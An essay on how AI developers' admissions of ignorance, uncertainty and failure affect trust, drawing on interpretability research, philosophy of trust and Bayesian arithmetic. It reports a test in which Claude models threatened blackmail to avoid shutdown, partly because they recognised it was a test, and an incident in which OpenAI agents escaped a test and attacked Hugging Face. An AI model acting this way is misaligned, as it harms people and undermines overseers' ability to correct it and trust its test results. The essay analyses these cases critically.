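# How admitting uncertainty and failure affects trust in AI developers

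## What AI developers admit, and what it means to trust them

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose AI models. They ask the public, businesses and governments to rely on these models. They also make admissions, which are public statements that they do not know something, are unsure of it, or have failed. Some people think admissions earn developers trust that they deserve. Others think admissions scare people away from companies that deserve trust, or that companies make them mainly because they benefit from doing so. This dispute confuses whether an admission raises or lowers trust with whether the developer deserves the trust that results.

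In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He thought they were right to be concerned, and called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This is an unusual admission for a manufacturer to make about a product it sells. How it should affect trust depends on what Amodei meant and how much of it is still true.

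### What "we do not understand" means

Ordinary software behaves as it does because a programmer wrote instructions. In one of Amodei's examples, a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody wrote code for tipping, and anyone who wonders how it works can read that code. Nobody writes code like this for the things a language model does. Its developer chooses an architecture (the general layout of the calculation), a large body of text and a training procedure. The procedure, rather than a person, then sets billions of numbers, adjusting them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Amodei compares this to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but cannot foresee the plant's exact shape or easily explain it afterwards.

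Developers can see every calculation inside their own models. A model consists largely of neurons, small units that each compute a number from other numbers and pass it on. Researchers can record every neuron at once, switch any of them off and try any input they like. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* pointed out that this makes experiments far easier than on a brain. But a researcher can trace the whole calculation that produced a word and still have no short account of what it was doing, and so no way to tell what the model will do with an input that nobody has tried. Amodei described three practical consequences: developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour in advance, they discover jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) only by trying things, and lenders cannot use a model that nobody can explain where the law requires them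 to explain mortgage decisions.

For years the neurons seemed to be the obstacle. Amodei described the vast majority of them as "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping mixtures. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the mixtures into cleaner "features". Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but Amodei suspected that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more.

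*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged much of this picture by arguing that the field had misread its own evidence. From preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and some 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

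In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more firmly. They wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart from the subject a neuron responds to than text on a closely related subject.

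Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers working at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model responds to both a question about password cracking and one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the name of the Gospel and part of the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

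So Amodei's sentence is out of date as a description of a model's parts, but has held up rather better as a description of the whole. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word). The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of any single prediction gets longer as models grow. Another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though the critic expected some of them to.

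The companies' own reports are mixed too. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of patterns inside Claude that researchers can read as words and that the model uses in multi-step reasoning. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Anthropic does not know what mechanism determines which concepts enter the set. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. At the end of 2026, researchers can say what most neurons do in the open models they have examined most closely, but none of this work lets a developer calculate from a frontier model's neurons what it will do in an untested situation.

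An admission can become outdated. A developer that repeated the 2025 sentence unchanged today would understate what researchers know, which would also be inaccurate, even if it sounded modest.

### Ignorance, uncertainty and failure

Amodei's sentence is an admission of ignorance ("we do not know how it works"). Developers also admit uncertainty ("we estimate this, within these limits") and failure ("this went wrong and we were responsible"). Each kind of admission gives an audience different information.

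A company's ignorance about how its AI works is of little use in comparing it with other companies when the whole field shares that ignorance. Amodei was careful to say that the problem belonged to Anthropic and to "the field at large". But the company still chooses to sell a product that it knows it does not understand. This ignorance also leaves outsiders little to check.

Statements of uncertainty give outsiders more to check. In the same essay, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. Anyone will be able to check that prediction by 2035, and a speaker who makes many such estimates builds a record that others can score. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% is another example, because it comes with a stated limit, which is that it covers only the cases they sampled.

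An admission of failure identifies who was responsible, as Cammarata's essay shows. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, found a circuit in an image model that became the original illustration of superposition. Cammarata now says that they misread it, and that evidence of this kind helped convince much of the field that networks are tangled. The mistake mostly affected other researchers, who took up more roundabout methods. When a developer fails, the failure may harm customers or people who never used the product, and the audience will want to know whether the company lacked skill or honesty.

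Whether a statement admits uncertainty or failure can depend on what the developer claimed beforehand. Anthropic has a test in which Claude, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it made the threat some of the time. The company concluded that the model's earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Taken alone, this is an admission of uncertainty about what the test result showed. If a developer had already told customers that the result proved the model safe, the same finding would be an admission of failure.

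### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act competently and honestly. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a party deserve trust, chiefly competence and integrity. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when its level matches how trustworthy the party is.

More trust is therefore not always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, later published as the book *A Question of Trust*. Her first lecture, *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), began with Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. Her fourth, *Trust and Transparency*, warned that openness can improve trust but can also add to the ways of deceiving the public. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild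 trust'?*, she said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," and gave the example of savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their money. She recommends trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused". Lerner's review of the book, also titled *A Question of Trust*, reports her view that it is unreasonable to withhold trust until one has ruled out every possible deception.

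*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives the fullest account of these ideas for AI models. It argues that trust requires having something to lose, so an experiment that asks people whether they "trust" a model with a trivial task does not measure trust. It also argues that a statement of trust must specify what the person trusts the model to do, which it calls a contract. "I trust this model" is incomplete in the same way as "I trust my brother", since someone might trust a brother with the car keys but not with the accounts.

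Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, so a level of trust that matches the model's quality is not enough. Suppose a model is accurate, but its users trust it because it has an attractive interface. Their level of trust is right, and nothing bad follows for now, but they would go on trusting the model if it got worse. Jacovi and Miller propose measuring trust, changing how good the model really is, and measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes shows how much of it was warranted. They wrote about models, and a company differs in that it can choose what to reveal about itself, but the same test can be applied to a developer by asking whether people would trust it less if it had behaved worse.

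Jacovi and Miller also describe two routes to warranted trust in a model. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding the reasoning sound. Extrinsic trust comes from results, such as a track record, a test or an expert's opinion, much as patients trust a doctor whose diagnoses have usually been right. A developer that admits it does not understand its model largely rules out intrinsic trust for everyone else, so trust has to rest on testing. The blackmail result matters beyond one odd scenario because a test supports trust only if the model behaves the same way in use, and Anthropic had found a reason to doubt that it does.

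### A claim, a product, a company, an industry

Naming the contract also shows that "trust in AI" covers at least four things. A person may trust a claim, for instance that readable patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. A person may trust a product to do a job, such as summarising a legal contract without leaving out a clause. Trusting a company is broader, because it includes expecting the company to say so when the product fails. A person may also trust or distrust the whole industry without knowing much about how its companies differ.

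One admission can raise some kinds of trust and lower others. A reader of Amodei's essay might reasonably become warier of using any language model where a rare mistake would be disastrous, but more inclined to believe what Amodei next says about Claude's limits. The same reader might also think worse of competitors who had said nothing, or of the whole industry for selling what it cannot explain. Answers to a poll question about "trust in AI" could reflect any of these reactions.

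The four are still connected. Few customers can properly test a frontier model themselves, so most trust the product because they trust someone's word about it, often the developer's.

### When lower trust is the better outcome

In an invented case, a hospital uses a model to summarise 1,000 referral letters a week, 800 typed and 200 handwritten. The hospital does not know that the model copies drug doses correctly from the typed letters but gets 5% of the handwritten ones wrong.

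| | Staff rely on the summary | Staff reread the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Typed letters (the model is trustworthy) | Warranted trust: the hospital saves time safely | Too little trust: staff recheck 800 sound summaries |
| Handwritten letters (the model is not trustworthy) | Too much trust: ten wrong doses a week get through | Warranted distrust: staff can catch the errors |

At first the staff rely on all 1,000 summaries a week. Then the developer admits that the product makes mistakes with handwritten letters, so the staff start rereading those and rely only on the 800 summaries of typed letters. They trust the product less, in the sense that they rely on fewer of its summaries, and patients are safer as a result.

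The effect of the admission depends largely on its wording. If the developer had said only that its model "can make mistakes", the staff, used to such notices, might have changed nothing, and the ten wrong doses would have continued. Or they might have gone back to reading everything, which would have moved the typed letters into the cell for too little trust. Too little trust also hurts the party that deserves more of it. "It's very miserable if you're trustworthy but not trusted," O'Neill told an interviewer in Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill*.

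Jacovi and Miller give a more extreme version of the same point, using a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows which cases the model tends to get right, a user has good reason to trust it on those cases, even though its accuracy has not changed. Knowing where a system fails can make it more usable than a general assurance would.

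The developer's interests differ somewhat from the hospital's. Gresham College's lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well, but that misplaced trust can be very valuable to people in the business of duping others. Even an honest developer can be tempted to leave misplaced trust uncorrected, because while nobody knew about the handwriting, the developer had a customer for 200 more summaries a week.

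The causal test also applies to the admission itself. The hospital's managers may think better of the developer because it admitted the flaw. If they would have thought just as well of it for admitting a trivial flaw, or for admitting this one after hiding it for a year, then the admission affected them the same way the attractive interface affected its users.

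## The argument that candour builds deserved trust

Defenders of candour think a serious admission is better evidence of honesty than an attractive interface, because a dishonest developer would usually avoid making such an admission. They also argue that admissions show customers where to be careful, and that a developer loses far more when somebody else finds a fault it has hidden than when it admits the fault itself.

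### Statements that hurt the speaker

Courts rely on a similar argument. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. When the speaker cannot testify, the *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that no reasonable person would have made them without believing them. The committee that advised on the federal rule reasoned, as quoted in a report by the New Jersey Courts, that people do not make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

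This gives a court grounds to believe one statement, even from a habitual liar. Defenders of candour go further and conclude that the speaker is probably honest about other things too. That follows only if honest speakers make damaging admissions more often than dishonest ones.

The statement also has to be truly against the speaker's interests. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, repeated the committee's warning that a suspect in custody who confesses and implicates someone else may be trying "to curry favor with the authorities". When the head of an AI company says the whole industry's products are dangerous, the statement implicates competitors too, so it may harm the company less than it seems to.

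### How one admission changes two beliefs

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when an admission should make a listener rely on a developer more. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is honest and, independently, an 80% chance that it is competent. She thinks a product has a 20% chance of a serious fault if its developer is competent, and a 60% chance if its developer is incompetent. She expects an honest developer to admit such a fault 90% of the time, and a dishonest one 10% of the time. The developer then admits a serious fault.

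She multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by how likely the admission would be if it were true, then divides by the total:

- Honest: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%, up from 50%
- Competent: (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%, down from 80%

The developer's assurances are safe to rely on only if the developer is both honest and competent. She put the chance of that at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% before the admission, and should now put it at 0.9 × 0.57 = 51%, so she has reason to rely on the developer more even though she thinks it is less competent.

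Reliance should rise when perceived honesty grows by a larger factor than perceived competence shrinks. Here perceived honesty grew by a factor of 1.8 and perceived competence shrank by a factor of 1.4. But a listener who started out 90% sure that the developer was honest would rely on the developer less. Her belief in its honesty could rise only to 99%, while her belief in its competence would fall to 57%, so her overall figure would drop from 72% to 56%.

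The result also depends on how often dishonest developers make the same admission. The doubtful listener should rely more on the developer only if dishonest developers admit such faults less than about 39% of the time. If they admit them as often as honest ones do, she learns nothing about the developer's honesty, and her overall figure falls from 40% to 29%.

Candour should therefore help most with people who suspect developers of lying, and Amodei thinks AI companies face such a public. In a post on X on 15 August 2026, he denied that he was to blame for public gloom about AI. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as calling the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In the passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on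 his blog, Amodei traced this distrust back decades and said AI leaders' warnings were not its main cause.

Amodei said that for public credibility, honesty about risks was "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" ignoring them. He did not expect honesty to win back trust by itself, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". A cure would be evidence of competence, which an admission of fault cannot provide.

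### When "I don't know" is the right answer

Admitting ignorance can damage a reputation for competence less than admitting a fault does. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models an expert who wants to look competent to a decision-maker. In the model, a competent expert learns the answer whenever it is discoverable, and an incompetent expert never learns anything. "I don't know" can therefore come from an incompetent expert or from a competent one facing an impossible question. The decision-maker cannot tell which, so the admission harms the expert's reputation, and experts who do not know are tempted to guess.

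In Backus and Little's model, checking later whether a guess was right does not remove the temptation to guess. Competent and incompetent experts are in the same position when they face an impossible question, and both do better by guessing. Backus and Little's solution is to check whether anyone could have answered the question. Only a competent expert knows this in advance, so anyone who bluffs risks being caught giving a confident answer to an impossible question.

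This helps explain why Amodei could, without looking incompetent to specialists, admit in 2025 that Anthropic did not understand how its models worked. Other interpretability researchers knew that nobody had the answer, and would have doubted a company that claimed to have it. A customer with no access to those researchers might have taken the same admission as a sign of incompetence. Backus and Little suggest that organisations have other experts manage their experts, because they can tell whether a question is hard or has just been answered badly.

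### Knowing where to rely

Even if an admission reveals nothing about a developer's character, listeners can use it to decide what to check, as the hospital staff did once they knew about the handwritten letters. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this argument about scientific advice, saying that expert knowledge has little practical value "unless its recipients know how sound it is". It adds that knowledge can do harm, either by creating unwarranted confidence or by being stated so hesitantly that overstated claims displace it.

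Clément Delangue applied this reasoning to AI after OpenAI's models escaped an internal test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models that he runs. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported that he asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". Specifically, he wanted the agents' traces, which record what engineers asked the models to do and each step the models took. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), he said that traces would show whether the mistake lay with a person, the surrounding system or the AI.

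These explanations give customers different reasons for caution. If an engineer set up one test badly, a customer using the same model in a well-built system may have little new to worry about. If the model understood that it was attacking another company and carried on, the customer should worry about every system that uses it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a transcript that could help settle which explanation is right. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it rationalised what it did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted more details "so we can learn from it". Confirming that the attack had happened could not, by itself, answer these questions.

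Delangue had interests of his own, but they don't make the traces less useful to a customer. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that he also asked OpenAI to commit $100 million of computing power to help his company's community build cyber defences. His business depends on people sharing AI models openly.

Delangue also wants the law to require companies to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents. An effective law would make dishonest developers disclose about as often as honest ones, so a disclosure would no longer be much evidence of honesty. Customers would still learn more about where the products fail, because the developers least likely to volunteer this information would have to disclose it. Hugging Face's own announcement of the attack was only partly voluntary, since Delangue described it as "kind of like a mandatory disclosure".

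### When somebody else finds the fault

If the developer in the earlier example says nothing and a journalist exposes the fault, both listeners' belief in its competence falls to 57%, as it did after the admission. Their belief in its honesty also falls, because it did not admit the fault.

| Chance that the developer is both honest and competent | At the start | After it admits the fault | After somebody else exposes the fault |
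|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful listener (50% sure it is honest) | 40% | 51% | 6% |
| Trusting listener (90% sure it is honest) | 72% | 56% | 29% |

With the doubtful listener, the developer does better by admitting the fault, even if nobody would ever have found it. But if silence leaves the trusting listener at 72%, hiding the fault from her gives a better average result when the chance of exposure is below about 36%. On these invented numbers, the most trusted developers have the strongest reason to stay quiet. Experiments on who discloses first give a better idea of how real audiences react.

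Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks audiences may sense concealment without knowing what is being concealed. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he wrote in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). His example was SB 1047, a California bill that he described as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. Soares argued that people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports, and that politicians therefore saw the bill as an attempt to protect established companies.

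A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill thought it failed because it was already slightly too controversial. Soares conceded that the episode fitted both his own view and his friend's. His better evidence came from early readers of a blunt book about extinction that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recalled that, of the seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and the readers were judging a nonprofit's warning about other people's products. A company that admits a fault in its own product may get a different reception.

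Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, were harsher about partial candour. They accused people in AI safety of privately believing that work on human-level AI should stop while publicly supporting milder policies, and said that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying". They accepted that anyone who became honest would "suffer a personal hit in the short term". The benefit would come later and go to everyone, because each person who speaks openly makes it easier for others to do the same. This argument is awkward to put to a company, because the company would take the hit while its competitors shared the benefit.

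Some readers denied that leaving things out is lying. One described policy advocates who sincerely warn about AI-designed bioweapons but rarely mention AI takeover, which worries them more. The commenter thought this acceptable unless somebody asked about takeover directly and got a misleading answer. Whether or not the omission counts as lying, an audience that later learns about the larger worry has reason to discount the advocates' next warning. A developer that accurately reports a minor fault but omits a worse one runs the same risk.

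Leahy and Alfour also criticised Amodei himself for presenting a halt to AI development as an extreme position. All three defend honesty about AI's dangers, but they disagree about whether Amodei has practised it.

### Hearing an admission and judging its cost

The case for candour depends on listeners being able to tell whether an admission hurts the developer who makes it. The developer in the hospital example lost business by admitting the handwriting errors. It is much harder to see what a developer loses by giving a general warning about AI. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* found that Anthropic's warnings had not stopped it from gaining customers, and that businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue. When asked about the charge that Anthropic's approach was "safety theater", Amodei replied that people could verify some of it now,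 while the rest "will depend on the future". Until his predictions can be checked, listeners have to judge them partly by what they already think of him.

Different audiences may also interpret the same statement differently. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that engineers, safety researchers, investors and business customers see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, while the general public mainly hears that AI is dangerous. If so, candour works worst on the doubtful listeners who, according to the arithmetic, have the most to gain from it. Gioino cites polls showing distrust of AI and examples from advertising, but this evidence cannot show whether Anthropic's warnings caused the distrust.

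Many people never hear the admissions. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that most laypeople and policy makers have not heard of extinction risks from AI, despite years of public warnings. Others hear only part of what a developer said. Amodei complained in his August post that social media clips often made him sound gloomier than he was, in order to get clicks. Detailed admissions about a product are also easy to miss, because developers often publish them in long technical documents. An admission would not have made the hospital's patients safer if nobody there had read it.

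## The argument that candour can destroy trust that is deserved

Candour can also backfire with people who hear all of it, because an honest account of good work may sound like a confession of bad work to anyone with a mistaken idea of what good work looks like. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, Stephen John (2018) used climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Few outsiders can judge AI developers' work either, but John's argument relies on an assumption that is much safer to make about climate scientists than about companies.

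### How an honest account can mislead

John starts with how non-experts learn from experts. Moore (2018) explains in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that non-experts make two judgments, at least implicitly. The first is that they should accept any claim that meets scientific standards of evidence. The second is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for scientists asserting a claim is that it meets those standards. Climate sceptics typically accept the first judgment but doubt the second.

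Most people have never seen a scientific institution at work, so they judge it by what they imagine good science to be. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, gives the example of dogmatism. People may think it is always bad in a scientist, but a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until somebody can gather enough evidence for it. John's argument then has three steps:

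1. The public has a false picture of how good science works.
2. Openness shows people that real science does not match the picture.
3. They conclude that the science is bad, and stop trusting scientists who deserve trust.

John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009, hackers released thousands of emails from climate scientists shortly before an international summit. In one, a scientist wrote of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". In another, the same scientist promised to keep two papers out of a major climate report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Moore says that closer inspection found nothing like corruption or fraud, and that most of the controversy came from lay people misreading how scientists talk in private. *Climategate* (2013) describes an American poll taken six weeks later, in which just over half of those surveyed had followed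 the story. Of these, 47% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and a slightly larger share said they had less trust in climate scientists.

John concludes that scientists may sometimes "well-lead" the public, that is, lead them to true beliefs by hiding uncertainties or claiming more precision than the evidence supports. Figdor repeats John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because that will bring help. The townsfolk come to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger. John still thinks honesty should be the default, and accepts that openness might make trust sturdier in the long run by teaching people how science works.

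He also forbids "wishful speaking", which he defines in *Scientific deceit* (2018) as making a claim because of the benefits of having people believe it, when the evidence does not establish it. His example is an epidemiologist who calls a vaccine safe without enough evidence, to keep vaccination rates up. A developer that called its model safe without enough evidence, to keep customers, would be doing the same thing.

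### Testing the three steps

The first step has some support. John's *Certainty and the Limits of Science* reports that Patrick Vallance, Britain's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, worried that much of the public equates science with its finished results. In practice, scientists keep challenging those results.

But some public expectations that experts fail to meet are reasonable. Hyde (2025), in *There Is a Cost to Being Honest About Science*, says that trust in American doctors fell after a law exposed their ties to drug companies, because many people think doctors should have no such ties. Hyde treats this expectation as too high. However, *Scientific deceit* cites a comparison of 96 studies of the drug sertraline. All 55 studies that its manufacturer, Pfizer, funded and controlled reported positive results, while the other 41 had far more mixed results. A patient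 who becomes warier on learning that a drug company pays her doctor may be following a sensible rule.

Climategate is also an awkward example of openness, because the scientists did not choose to publish the emails and had no chance to explain them first. In some emails, they discussed how to avoid handing over data and get round freedom of information requests. Some people may therefore have lost trust because the scientists had been secretive, and the poll cannot separate this reaction from a reaction to openness itself. People who said they were "more certain" may also have had doubts already.

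Figdor doubts that a false picture of science makes trust fragile. She argues that people who saw how science is really done would keep trusting it if they had no alternative, and that trust has become fragile because the internet and cable television offer so many other sources to believe. Trust in science may also be less fragile than John fears. *How science can keep public trust in an age of doubt*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, cites a 2025 survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, which found that most people in most countries trust scientists.

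### When careful testing looks like failure

John's argument fits AI developers best when they publish safety test results. In some of these tests, researchers try everything they can think of to make a model misbehave, so the developer that tries hardest may have the most failures to report. Many people assume that a good product passes its tests, so they may trust that developer less.

In a hypothetical case, one developer makes 10,000 attempts to get its model to misbehave and succeeds 40 times. Its competitor makes 100 equally difficult attempts and succeeds once. The first model fails in 0.4% of attempts and the second in 1%, but a newspaper could truthfully report 40 failures for the first company and one for the second. Readers who did not know how many attempts each had made would trust the wrong company more.

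Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI provides training in AI, thinks the public has misread a real test in a similar way. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he discusses the test in which Claude threatened blackmail. Skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, he says, but news reports led many people to think it had behaved this way naturally. Accurate coverage would have explained how artificial the situation was and how often the model made the threat in it.

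Ng also blames leading AI companies for exaggerating the danger of their products, such as by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He thinks this "has done real damage to trust in our field". He cites a survey in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, but the survey does not show why. Ng still wants people in AI to speak truthfully about both benefits and harms, and says the field has to be "genuinely worthy of trust". He objects to inaccurate warnings, which a developer can avoid while publishing its failures.

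### What happens when experts must explain themselves

O'Neill doubts that openness produces trust even when the audience has no false picture. In her Reith Lectures, she observed that "trust seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced". This is weak evidence, because other things changed over the same years, and she argued in the same lectures that people may only be telling pollsters that they trust less. Her explanation is more persuasive. She argues that deception destroys trust but secrecy alone does not, since people trust relatives and doctors who keep many things private. Publishing more information often does little to prevent deception, and people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth".

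O'Neill thinks people can place trust well only if they can trace a claim to its source and check it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), she said of corporations that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with less time or knowledge often cannot understand or assess it. A developer can publish a long system card, the document that reports a new model's tests and known risks, without helping most customers judge whether the company is honest.

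C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2021), argues that transparency can also make experts worse at their work. When experts must justify themselves to non-experts, they cannot use many of their real reasons, because it takes expertise to follow them. They come under pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow, and this distorts what they say and do. Nguyen describes three degrees of distortion:

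- **Deception:** experts act as before but invent reasons for the public. A doctor might follow a trained instinct, then write down a reason that fits the official criteria.
- **Limitation:** experts do only what they can justify publicly. An arts agency under fire for funding unpopular plays might consider only plays likely to sell a decent number of tickets, but still choose the best of them.
- **Guidance:** experts adopt the public's measure as their own goal. The agency would then choose plays for their ticket sales.

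Charity Navigator long rated charities for donors mainly by how little they spent on overhead. This pushed charities to employ too few people to do their work well, though the measure seemed sensible to outsiders. If the public similarly judged AI developers by how many failures they reported, developers could look better by running fewer difficult tests.

One alternative is to judge experts by their results. Moore cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argued that fund managers do worse when they must explain their strategies than when clients look only at their returns. Moore points out that predictions of sea-level rise can't be judged this way, because people need to act before the results are known. Warnings about future AI systems have the same problem.

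Nguyen's argument applies less to voluntary admissions of ignorance, because a developer that says it does not know why its model did something has no need to invent a reason. Nguyen also thinks surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and their overseers are careful. Developers that profit from the products they assess have an obvious source of bias. Disclosing to other experts would distort developers' work less than disclosing to everyone, but it would not reassure people who distrust the whole AI industry.

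### "Nobody understands it" as an excuse

Admitting ignorance can also sound like refusing responsibility. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that Amodei was accurate, in context, when he said developers do not understand how their models work. But he thinks that by calling AI a "black box", the industry blurs the difference between what nobody knows and what companies have chosen not to tell. Developers know what data they used and how they assessed it. They also know what is in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, and how their software alters users' messages or the model's answers.

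When outsiders do not know what rules a model follows, Salvaggio writes, "That’s not a black box. It’s just a policy decision." His example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which he says owed its distinctive character to a line someone chose to put in its system prompt, asking for "truthful and based insights".

Salvaggio oversimplifies how models work when he says that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output. Anthropic's evidence that Claude uses readable internal patterns in multi-step reasoning suggests that output depends on more than frequency. But his point about responsibility does not depend on this. The developer in the hospital example may not know why its model misreads handwriting, but it knows how many handwritten letters it tested and that it decided to sell the product anyway.

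If the developer mentions only what it does not know, some of the hospital's staff may blame the technology and trust the company too much. Others may hear an excuse and distrust a company that was ready to take responsibility. The developer can prevent both mistakes by also saying what it decided despite not knowing.

### Why hiding things is risky

Well-leading works only while the audience does not know about it. Hyde makes the same point about lying, and adds that "the truth usually comes out in the end". He cannot know how often it does, because nobody can count undiscovered secrets. But a developer that hides things as a policy has many secrets. If it hides ten faults, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one comes out is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Customers then have reason to suspect that it is hiding other things too.

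Experts may also be wrong about what the public can handle. Moore cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. A developer that keeps a test result secret because it expects the public to overreact is also predicting how other people will behave, and it benefits from believing that prediction.

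John's position also faces a moral objection. John forbids wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs as tools for getting something else, and Figdor replies that the shepherd who invents a pack of wolves does the same. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position as paternalism. Hyde prefers to correct the public's false picture. A developer could do this by explaining, before it publishes any failures, that its researchers were trying to cause them.

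### The premise that the speaker deserves trust

John's third step is that people stop trusting scientists "who deserve trust", but the first two steps do not establish that the scientists deserve it. In the climate case, peer review and the inquiries after the leak provide separate evidence that they do. Without such evidence, the argument shows only that openness can lower trust, which is sometimes the right result. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, would have been better off if they had seen his real accounts and trusted him less.

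The premise that the trust is deserved is weaker for AI developers than for climate scientists. *Scientific deceit* says that people defer to scientists because they expect them, as part of their job, to report only well-supported claims, which they do not necessarily expect of used car salesmen. An AI developer employs scientists but also sells what they study, so it is more like Pfizer than a panel of climate scientists. It also controls much of the evidence about its newest models.

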